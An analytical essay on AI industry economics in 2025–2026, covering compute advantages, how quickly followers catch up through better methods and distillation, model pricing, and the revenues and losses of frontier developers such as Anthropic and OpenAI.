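Google had, according to Second Thoughts, almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, but it was still losing in mid-2026. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June. In August, 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* relayed a SemiAnalysis report that Google had probably shelved the model and that its best released model put it eighth among developers on the Intelligence Index, behind Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese companies. The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* confirms that Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro. In those months, Google also reorganised its DeepMind laboratory, DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis stepped aside, and several leaders of the Gemini project left.

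At the end of September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a larger model than its earlier Pro models. Gemini 4 Carbon followed four weeks later and took first place with a score of 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Carbon scored 9 points more than Argon at the same price and nearly the same cost per task, so most of the gain probably came from further training or better methods rather than a bigger model.

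Carbon's lead lasted thirteen days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65. Xataka's *Google tuvo el mejor modelo de IA durante trece días* notes that for almost all that time only selected partners could use Carbon. However, Google kept improving its models. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* gives Google's cheaper Neon a score of 61, above Carbon's original result.

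Google went from eighth place to first in eleven weeks. The larger model and the reorganisation came at the same time, so outsiders can't tell which contributed more. But few companies could have abandoned a flagship model and had a stronger one ready three months later. Abundant compute did not prevent Google's failure, but it probably made the recovery much faster. A smaller developer that wastes its one big training run may have to wait for new investors before trying again.

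### Anthropic

Anthropic had the opposite problem, with leading models but too little compute. Second Thoughts describes frequent outages in the first half of 2026. At least three times, Anthropic accidentally made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse while trying to save computing power, and one of these faults lasted more than a month. Many insiders still considered Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in the areas that mattered most, especially coding. The best explanation seems to be that Anthropic concentrated on coding while OpenAI divided its effort among video, shopping and wearable devices.

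This does not show that Anthropic could have led cheaply. It was already one of the few companies spending billions on its models, and it has since bought compute wherever it could. Its arrangements with SpaceX come to about $3.1 billion a month, according to New York Times figures repeated by IBTimes UK. Six months at that rate would cost twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Its case does show that a company can get the compute for a leading model without owning it, by renting chips from a rival that failed to build such a model, provided the rival is willing to rent them out.

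### Necessary but not sufficient

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute, and the cases are consistent with this. Second Thoughts counts only five companies that could spend billions of dollars on a cutting-edge model: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Every company that has held first place since April 2025 is one of these five. Developers with fewer resources have come close, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, but none has led.

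For scale to secure a lead *reliably*, compute must be sufficient, or nearly so, and the record offers little support for that. Meta has not led with any of these models, xAI led for a month by less than the margin of error, and Google fell to eighth place despite having some of the largest resources in the industry. However, none of these companies had ten times the training compute of its main rivals, so an advantage as large as A's might still be enough. Grok 4 and GPT-5 come closest to such a gap, and GPT-5 did better with the smaller training run.

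Selection makes compute look more powerful than it is. Second Thoughts describes how early success attracts investment, customers and talented staff, which bring further success. A developer with good methods therefore ends up with more compute, and in a regression across developers, the effect of the methods can appear as an effect of compute. The developer effects remove permanent differences between companies but not a company's improvement over time. Investors also soon supply compute to small developers with outstanding know-how, so it is hard to find one that still has little compute.

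Meta, Google and xAI are a better test of what spending achieves, because much of their money came from other businesses or a wealthy founder rather than from the success of their models. They have also achieved the least relative to what they spent. With only three companies, that could be bad luck. The comparison may also understate the effect of spending, because a company that has fallen behind may spend heavily to catch up.

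Failed models also tend to be missing from the data. Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, so it will never appear in a dataset like that of Mertens and colleagues, however much compute went into it. A company planning a run of A's size has to allow for the chance that the model will fail, but a curve fitted only to released models leaves that chance out.

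## Accounting for how followers catch up

Performance that first required a frontier-sized training run soon requires far less compute. According to Mertens and colleagues, the compute required for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 between late 2022 and early 2025. Methods shared across the field account for a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of about 1,000 came from private know-how and the design of individual models, and probably also from training smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. A follower therefore has several ways to reach the leader's present level with less compute than the leader used.

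### Cheaper chips

The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If nothing else changed, B would need nearly six years to afford a training run of A's present size. The gains come in jumps. Performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A follower misses such a jump if export controls keep it from buying the new chips, or if bigger customers have already reserved them.

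### Better methods and the people who know them

Better methods can save much more compute than cheaper chips can, but the savings vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer cut training compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, while multi-query attention, which makes finished models cheaper to run, did not cut it at all. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the Chinchilla recipe cuts compute by a factor of two to four at frontier scale.

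DeepMind published that recipe, so B can use it for free. Publication also spares B many failed experiments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers find this out only by running large experiments, and A can afford more of those than B. Once a developer releases a large model and describes how it works, B knows which ideas worked at large scale.

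Secrecy only partly prevents followers from learning from a leader's work. OpenAI did not publish its training recipe for o1, but the model's release showed that long reasoning worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model within months. As a follower, DeepSeek had little reason to hide its model's reasoning, and R1 displayed it to users. Mowshowitz writes that this forced other developers to show their models' reasoning too.

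Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the progress came from a few big changes, so B might catch up quickly after one of them and then slowly for years.

Staff who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps followers catch up. It could help a lot, since developers differ so much in know-how. If a recruit helped B train twice as efficiently, the gain would equal about seven and a half months of progress, assuming efficiency triples each year. A can pay its researchers more to stay, and trade-secret law forbids them to take documents, but those who leave still remember which ideas did not work. California, where most leading American developers are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor.

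### Learning from the leader's outputs

To distil A's model, B sends it many questions, collects the answers, discards the poor ones and trains its own model to produce the rest. If A's parameters are public, B can also train its model to match the probabilities that A's model gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Distillation is especially useful for hard problems, because B's model can learn from a good solution that A's model wrote, even if it might solve the problem only once in 1,000 attempts by itself.

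Distillation can greatly reduce a model's size and training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT was also tiny by today's standards, and the reductions for frontier models may be quite different.

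American developers accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission. According to the website dearhueman, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in a memo to members of Congress in February 2026. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 suspicious exchanges with its Claude models by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fake accounts. According to Fudan University, a White House memo in April described "deliberate, industrial-scale" copying through proxy accounts.

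If each exchange has 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contain about 7 billion tokens, or a tenth of a percent of what B needs under the Chinchilla recipe. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but a lot for post-training.

A can close suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer may ask and hide its model's reasoning. But the answers B needs are the same ones A sells to ordinary customers, who may also post them online. A could protect its best model by offering it only to selected partners, but it would lose most of its sales. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so export controls would limit it. This argument is stronger for training a large model on the answers than for collecting them, which takes little more than accounts and money.

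### Estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers cannot observe efficiency gains directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains, they usually measure them as the improvement that extra compute does not explain, much as economists measure productivity as the growth that labour and capital do not explain. Improvements from cleaner text and practice on benchmark questions therefore also count as efficiency gains.

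Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed the loss of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which every parameter and token counts for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3 times a year. Their 95 percent range corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8 to 6.3 times.

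Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, with the method behind the ECI, and assumed that

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same ability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that is about 6 times less each year. But k comes from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives about 4 times a year, and using the Llama 3.1 models alone gives about 20.

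The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it takes the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to the decline in compute. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a factor of about 60 in an average with subjective weights. The study forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

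These studies differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) counted only pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text, and their data ends before the first reasoning models. MIRI's data runs from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. Ho and colleagues (2025) left out models known to be distilled, but MIRI did not. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring how fast methods improve, but B may use distillation, so MIRI's estimate is closer to what B wants to know.

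An estimate based on the model with the least compute at each score is also more likely to be exaggerated than a statistical one, because it favours models whose compute has been underestimated and models tuned to the benchmark. It can also be too high when the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI calculates that if this happened every month, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or more than 200 million times. The statistical estimates have a different weakness, because they assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting this could lower one estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

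Simpler comparisons support a gain of several times a year:

- OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same training compute. Epoch AI derives a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from such comparisons.
- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4 times by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.
- The cost of running models gives a similar answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, it has fallen at close to the rate that Ho and colleagues (2024) found for training.
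- MIRI compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it reasons at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to use.

Epoch AI's best guess is that methods become 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. At that rate, they would have become a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain came from better data, as developers replaced raw web pages with cleaned, targeted and machine-written text. A few methods whose benefits grow with scale may explain much of the rest, though Epoch AI is not sure that these explanations account for the whole gain. If it is right about data, poor text would slow B's catch-up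 more than a shortage of new algorithms would.

### How long B needs

If B's compute stays constant, the time it takes to make up a tenfold gap is

months = 12 × ln(10) / ln(yearly gain)

The table adds two cases in which B's compute grows. In one, B spends the same amount every year on ever cheaper chips. In the other, B's compute grows fivefold a year, as fast as the frontier's.

| Yearly gain from methods | Constant compute | Constant spending | Compute grows fivefold a year |
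|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 25 months | 18 months | 10 months |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 15 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 16 times (MIRI, median) | 10 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 60 times (MIRI, weighted average) | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

Most measured lags are between four and eight months. If followers' compute stayed constant, only the highest estimate of how fast methods improve would fit that range. But followers also buy more compute, and if theirs grows as fast as the frontier's, every estimate except the lowest fits. The observed lags therefore do not show that methods improve 60-fold a year.

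Other factors shorten the measured lag. The gap in compute is often less than tenfold, and a fivefold gap takes only 70 percent as long to close as a tenfold one. A follower can train towards public benchmarks or let its model use more tokens per answer. If the leader used its compute badly, as xAI seems to have done with Grok 4, the follower has less to make up than the difference in compute suggests.

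### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek's models convinced many people that a follower could match the frontier for almost nothing. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Both have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion for each token, which keeps them cheap to train and run. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that commentators also attributed the low cost to heavy use of reinforcement learning and to clever engineering by a company that export controls had cut off from the best chips.

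The quoted price of about $6 million covered only the computing time for training DeepSeek's V3. It left out the experiments that led to the design, failed runs, salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Many people compared it with the entire budgets of American developers, which Mowshowitz likens to comparing what DeepSeek spent on apples with what OpenAI spent on food. He writes that DeepSeek did spend less on a like-for-like comparison, but the difference was far smaller.

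V3's efficiency was roughly what the general trend would predict. If V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, it used between a thirteenth and a third of the compute publicly estimated for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. That means efficiency improved by a factor of about 2 to 4 a year. The true gain was larger because V3 was also the better model, but explaining it does not require a breakthrough that other developers lacked.

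R1 also came at a favourable time, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and a developer could still get most of the benefit with little compute. American developers released several models soon afterwards, and Mowshowitz writes that within two weeks it was very clear that they were still ahead. He expected DeepSeek's shortage of compute to become a bigger handicap as this kind of training grew. Epoch AI finds it less mysterious that R1 came close to o1 so quickly if methods improve several times a year, especially if DeepSeek also used a lot of distillation.

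### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, by contrast, came from a follower that scaled up. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that changes to the model's design, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, the company's model from the year before. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* misleadingly describes this as 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. By the Chinchilla formula, using compute 2.5 times as efficiently lowers the reducible loss by only 13 percent. The 2.5-fold gain is slightly below the lowest yearly estimate in the table, and it doesn't measure how Moonshot compares with American developers.

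K3's size probably mattered at least as much. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Training it on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, K3 took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or three times what Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. With the claimed efficiency gain, this would be about eight times as much effective compute. Mowshowitz also attributes many of K3's gains to its size, and expects Moonshot to be unable to repeat such an increase in size for a while.

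The White House had a different explanation. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Washington also accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and threatened sanctions. The administration still supported open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

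China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge. In a statement translated in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the ministry argues that the accusation lacks evidence and ignores how soon Chinese models follow American ones. It also says many American companies have distilled Chinese models. CSET notes that the ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models while calling the practice widespread in both countries.

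The ministry's point about timing is somewhat persuasive. Moonshot announced K3 only five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Five weeks is too short for the main training of such a large model, but long enough to use Fable's answers in post-training. This would fit Mowshowitz's impression that K3 is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training. He thinks distillation is clearly part of the explanation, but nowhere near all of it, and notes that K3's preliminary ECI score lies exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models.

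The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be another sign of distillation, but this evidence is weak. A model that learns from another's answers may do well only on the kinds of task those answers cover, but K3 could have the same weakness because Moonshot concentrated on coding and office work.

### Whether a borrower can overtake

Distillation alone cannot take B past A. Epoch AI notes that if nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can make existing models' abilities cheaper to reproduce, but it does not produce more advanced ones. B also has to wait until it can use A's model. If B then needs two months to collect its answers, train on them and release the result, B stays at least two months behind in everything it copies.

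B can go further by adding training of its own. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI trained o3 partly on outputs of GPT-4.5. On the scale of Ho and colleagues (2025), o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about nine months of frontier progress. If Epoch AI is right, o3 surpassed a model it learned from, presumably because OpenAI added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But OpenAI had plenty of compute for this stage. B would have only a tenth of A's compute, and A could apply the same training to a stronger model.

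A follower can overtake the leaders more easily on particular tasks than overall. The Indian Express reports that K3 ranked first in building the visible parts of websites and apps, where judges preferred its work about 76 percent of the time, compared with roughly 58 percent for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Moonshot itself concedes that K3 trails both models overall and that users will notice the difference.

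To overtake A overall, B needs something that A lacks, such as a better method or better data. If A's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in the model of a leader whose spending keeps rising, a six-month lag is a 3.7-fold gap in effective compute. A private improvement of that size would bring B level, and a larger one would put it ahead. This is plausible because developers already differ by more than that in how efficiently they use compute. But B would have to keep the improvement to itself long enough to benefit, which is difficult for developers that publish their models. Moonshot released K3's parameters and parts of the software behind it within two weeks of the announcement, which gave Anthropic and OpenAI access to anything in them that was better than their own methods.

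## Checking whether a technical lead earns a premium

Even if B catches up within months, A can profit from its lead if customers pay enough extra in the meantime. But if they see no useful difference between the two models, A has spent far more on training and still has to sell at B's price. The premium therefore depends on whether Premise 4, that a gap in measured performance is a gap in what matters, holds for customers.

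### How competition removes a premium

A commodity is a product that buyers will take from any seller, such as wheat of a given grade. The signs of a commodity market are interchangeable products, low switching costs, and prices close to marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit).

A language model's marginal cost is mostly the computing time needed to answer. Suppose A and B each pay $2 per million tokens for computing and charge $10. B can cut its price to $9 and attract A's customers, A can respond with $8, and so on until both charge about $2. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to remove all the profit. At $2, neither company recovers any of its training costs, which were much higher for A.

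*Up the Stack* (Narayanan and Kapur, July 2026) argues that selling a model's answers comes unusually close to this textbook case. At least three developers stay at the frontier with similar models and costs, and each can serve customers anywhere and change its prices at will. Customers can also switch easily, because routing software can send their requests to any developer's model.

A avoids the paradox if its model saves customers something that B's does not. Beyond B's price, a customer should be willing to pay roughly

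largest premium per task = (B's failure rate − A's failure rate) × cost of a failure

The earlier success rates per step were 96.5 percent for A's model and 95 percent for B's. If a failure costs the customer $20 in wasted work, A's model is worth 30 cents more on a one-step task. On a 20-step task where any mistake ruins the result, A's model succeeds 49 percent of the time and B's 36 percent, so A's is worth about $2.60 more. A customer with long tasks may therefore have good reason to pay more for A's model, even though, as Narayanan and Kapur point out, frontier models cluster near the top of most benchmarks.

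### The falling price of a fixed ability

*The Price of Progress* (November 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) reports a fall of more than 90 percent in under two years. That is consistent with the first estimate, but it could also mean a fall of little more than threefold a year.

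Customers pay for finished tasks, though, and the cost of those can fall more slowly than the price of a token:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

If the price per token falls by 80 percent but a newer model uses three times as many tokens because it reasons at length, the cost of an attempt falls by only 40 percent. The user's own time also limits the savings. If a task takes $2 in tokens and $20 of the user's time to check, even a free model would save only about 9 percent.

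Developers can also reduce the number of tokens a task uses. Anthropic claims that a task costs about 40 percent less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and that typical work costs about 25 percent less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes the company attributing both savings to lower prices and better efficiency, "while preserving our margins". Price cuts are therefore not always a sign of competition, because the developer's costs may have fallen just as much.

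Nor do falling prices for yesterday's ability show that today's lead is worthless. They apply to what A could already do some time ago, which B can now do too. If A keeps the price of its newest model constant while every existing ability gets cheaper, then

A's price ÷ B's price = (yearly price fall)^(lag in years)

If B trails A by six months and prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, A charges 2.2 to 3.2 times as much as B. A faster fall raises this ratio, provided that customers will still pay for the newest ability.

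Actual price differences can be much larger. According to the newsletter Big Technology, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, while Meta charges $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark. OpenAI's price is 8 times as high for input and nearly 12 times as high for output. But these are list prices, so checking whether OpenAI earns a premium also requires knowing how many customers pay them.

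### Signs that customers want the cheaper model

In July 2026, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released competitive models within eight days. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes this as a price war. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was competitive on coding benchmarks and cost less than half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came close to Opus on some tests at a fraction of the price. The article predicts six or more frontier developers instead of two or three, with much lower margins. In October, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra for work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

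The best evidence that customers are responding comes from Ramp, which handles business spending. Frontier models' share of its clients' AI spending fell from 53 percent at the start of August 2026 to 45 percent at the start of September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Big Technology that the competition came from other American models rather than Chinese or open-weight ones. Many companies were trying to control their AI bills and had begun using routers that send easy requests to cheaper models.

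This is a large shift for one month, but the share has gone up and down before. A smaller share does not necessarily mean lower sales, because if total spending grew by 18 percent that month, spending on frontier models would have stayed the same. Some of the shift may be due to the particular models on sale. Mowshowitz writes that users disliked Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and customers had not had time to move much of their spending to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

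Shares of spending and use can differ greatly. If frontier tokens cost ten times as much as others on average, frontier models with 45 percent of spending account for only about 8 percent of tokens. Cheap models therefore look more important when measured by tokens than by dollars. Cloutier and colleagues note that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice as many as OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. The two figures come from different dates, and the comparison leaves out revenue per token.

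Customers who can switch models most easily have spent most of their money on closed ones. On OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many competing models, closed providers took 96 percent of revenue in 2025. This is hard to explain if customers see the models as interchangeable. But that figure predates the price cuts of July 2026 and the strongest open-weight models. Meta and SpaceX also now sell cheap closed models, so a high closed share no longer means that customers are paying for the most advanced models.

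### What the accounts show

Sales at the two best-known frontier developers have grown extremely fast.

| Period | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating loss | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $10 billion | $10.9 billion |

These figures vary in reliability. Anthropic's 2025 figures, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), come from its share prospectus, which American rules require to include audited annual accounts. OpenAI's come from a leaked audited statement that the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The third-quarter figures are more recent but lack the assurance of a full annual audit, and OpenAI's come from press reports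 of a presentation to investors. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge caused by the rise in the company's value.

The two companies also count sales differently. iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the whole amount when a cloud company sells its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. In the first half of 2026, partner fees and marketing together took about 19 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Subtracting the same share from its third-quarter revenue would leave $13.7 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

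OpenAI had the highest ECI score for most of the year before Anthropic overtook it in revenue, so the best general score did not bring the most sales. A lead in a field where customers spend heavily, such as coding, may matter more. Anthropic owes much of its growth to its coding tool.

Anthropic's prices are also far above the cost of serving its customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying that cost, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. Morningstar puts the typical margin on frontier models at around 80 percent. In a commodity market, margins would be close to zero.

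But a shortage of computing power can also keep prices high. Undercutting works only if the cheaper seller can serve the customers it attracts, and Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. New capacity could therefore lower its prices even if its models stayed just as far ahead. According to Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, mainly because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Its latest customers probably cost more than average to serve.

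### Why high revenue can disappear

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or cancel with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic's own commitments total $895 billion through 2045, with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

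Relying on large customers also makes revenue less secure. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's prospectus attributes 5 to 7 percent of its revenue so far that year to customers that broke its rules, and OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* interprets this mainly as distillation, in which competitors train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's. If so, competitors paid Anthropic around $2 billion in nine months for help catching up.

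The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of Anthropic customers who spent $100 a year earlier were spending about $900 by September. This increase is strong evidence that they find the models useful. But we can't infer from it whether they would stay with a worse or more expensive model, because Anthropic's models were near the frontier throughout the period.

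Two other figures suggest that Anthropic's sales depend on keeping up. According to OnlyCFO, models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue. This is partly because customers routinely upgrade, so it doesn't show that the older models had lost all their value. Revenue growth also slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to their rivals, though he also mentions claims that customers use AI less in those months.

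Investors still expect a great deal from Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a total value of about $2 trillion, roughly 30 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace. But a share price is a forecast, and some buyers had other reasons to invest. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists Nvidia, Google, Broadcom, Microsoft and AMD among the companies that bought $26 billion of shares privately, and all five supply Anthropic with chips or computing power.

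### How long a premium has to last

A model costs money before it earns any, so A needs its premium to last until it has recovered the cost of development. The example makes these assumptions:

- Developing the model costs A $3 billion, including experiments and salaries.
- While the model leads, customers pay $600 million a month for it.
- Serving them takes 15 percent of this revenue, and partner fees and marketing take 19 percent, as at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. A keeps $396 million a month.
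- A sells the model for twelve months. When B catches up, A has to lower its price, but the lower price attracts enough new use to keep A's volume the same.

The time for which A needs the premium is then

months = (development cost − 12 × later monthly earnings) / (early monthly earnings − later monthly earnings)

| A's price after B catches up | A's later monthly earnings | Months of premium needed |
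|---|---|---|
| 75% of the original | $275 million | 0 |
| 50% of the original | $153 million | 4.8 |
| 20% of the original | $7 million | 7.5 |

Earnings fall faster than the price because serving the same volume still costs $90 million a month. Most measured lags are between four and eight months, so A's profit depends heavily on how far B's arrival pushes the price down. It depends just as much on how long A's model stays on sale. If A replaced the model after six months, the model would earn less than $2.4 billion even without competition, and A would need its next model to earn back the rest.

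Anthropic's figures imply a somewhat shorter time. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of Anthropic's research and development spending as a cost of sales would reduce the company's margin for the first half of 2026 from about 85 to 55.5 percent. This implies that research and development, including salaries, cost about $9.7 billion in total. Anthropic kept roughly $1.8 billion a month after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, so it needed 5.4 months of sales to pay for six months of development.

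Sales growth shortens the repayment time, because much of the work done in the first half of the year went into models that brought in revenue later, when sales were higher. If Anthropic kept the same share of its revenue in the third quarter, 2.6 months of sales would cover the same $9.7 billion. If sales stop growing but each new model still costs more than the last, the repayment time gets longer again.

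If B matches A's model for $300 million, a tenth of A's development cost, and sells half of A's volume at half of A's original price, with the same serving costs, it earns $76 million a month and recovers its investment in four months. B can therefore profit at a price too low to repay A's investment.

### Profit from products and lock-in

Morningstar is more optimistic about the leaders. It expects customers to keep paying extra for the newest abilities, and total use to grow faster than prices fall. It also argues that big developers are building lasting advantages, such as discounts on huge purchases of compute, training know-how and products that improve with use. Morningstar sells research and other services to investors, so it has a commercial interest in the sector, but no obvious interest in reaching this conclusion.

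Morningstar's argument depends on treating training as a factory that a developer builds once and then runs cheaply. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, the developer has to keep rebuilding the factory. Morningstar also says Anthropic became profitable in the first half of 2026, but this is true only of adjusted earnings, which leave out some costs. By the ordinary measure, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million. It is plausible that security concerns will keep large American customers from relying on Chinese models, as Morningstar expects, but according to Ramp the price pressure came from American rivals.

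Narayanan and Kapur also think the leading developers will probably escape the commodity trap, but they expect the profits in AI to come from products built on top of the models. They studied six industries that built expensive infrastructure, including railways, telecommunications and airlines, and found that the builders seldom kept much of the value they created. American railways earned an estimated 15 percent a year until 1860, while capacity was scarce. Once capacity caught up with demand, competition reduced profits and many companies went bankrupt.

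They support this with a calculation that makes the problem look worse than it is. If investors put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure and must recover it within five years, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue at a net margin of 5 percent. But net margin is normally calculated after deducting the cost of equipment, so this calculation counts the cost of the data centres twice. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar also disputes the historical pattern, and blames regulation for the low profits of the railway, electricity and telephone companies. The argument from price competition is stronger, but it applies to a future in which frontier progress has slowed and developers no longer have a clearly better model to sell every few months.

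An AI product can be hard to leave even when its model is easy to replace, because the assistant accumulates a company's documents, instructions and working habits, which the company would have to rebuild elsewhere. Developers can add to these switching costs with multi-year contracts, and Anthropic offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend. Some users also become attached to a model's manner, and their complaints led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. *Anthropic* (2026), by the Morningstar-owned research firm PitchBook, puts the half-life of benchmark leads at 6 to 12 months and argues that switching costs don't fade in the same way. But large customers also know about switching costs, and Narayanan and Kapur expect them to insist, before signing, on being able to move their data.

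If a company leads while customers are choosing a supplier, a short technical lead could bring in revenue long after a rival has caught up, because switching costs discourage customers from leaving. But switching costs protect whichever company already has the customers, and that need not be the one with the best model. Microsoft can add an assistant to office software that businesses already use. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, although only about 8.5 percent of them pay. Meta's Muse assistant, by contrast, works well on cheaper models, according to Big Technology, but had fewer than a million daily users a few weeks after launch despite heavy promotion.

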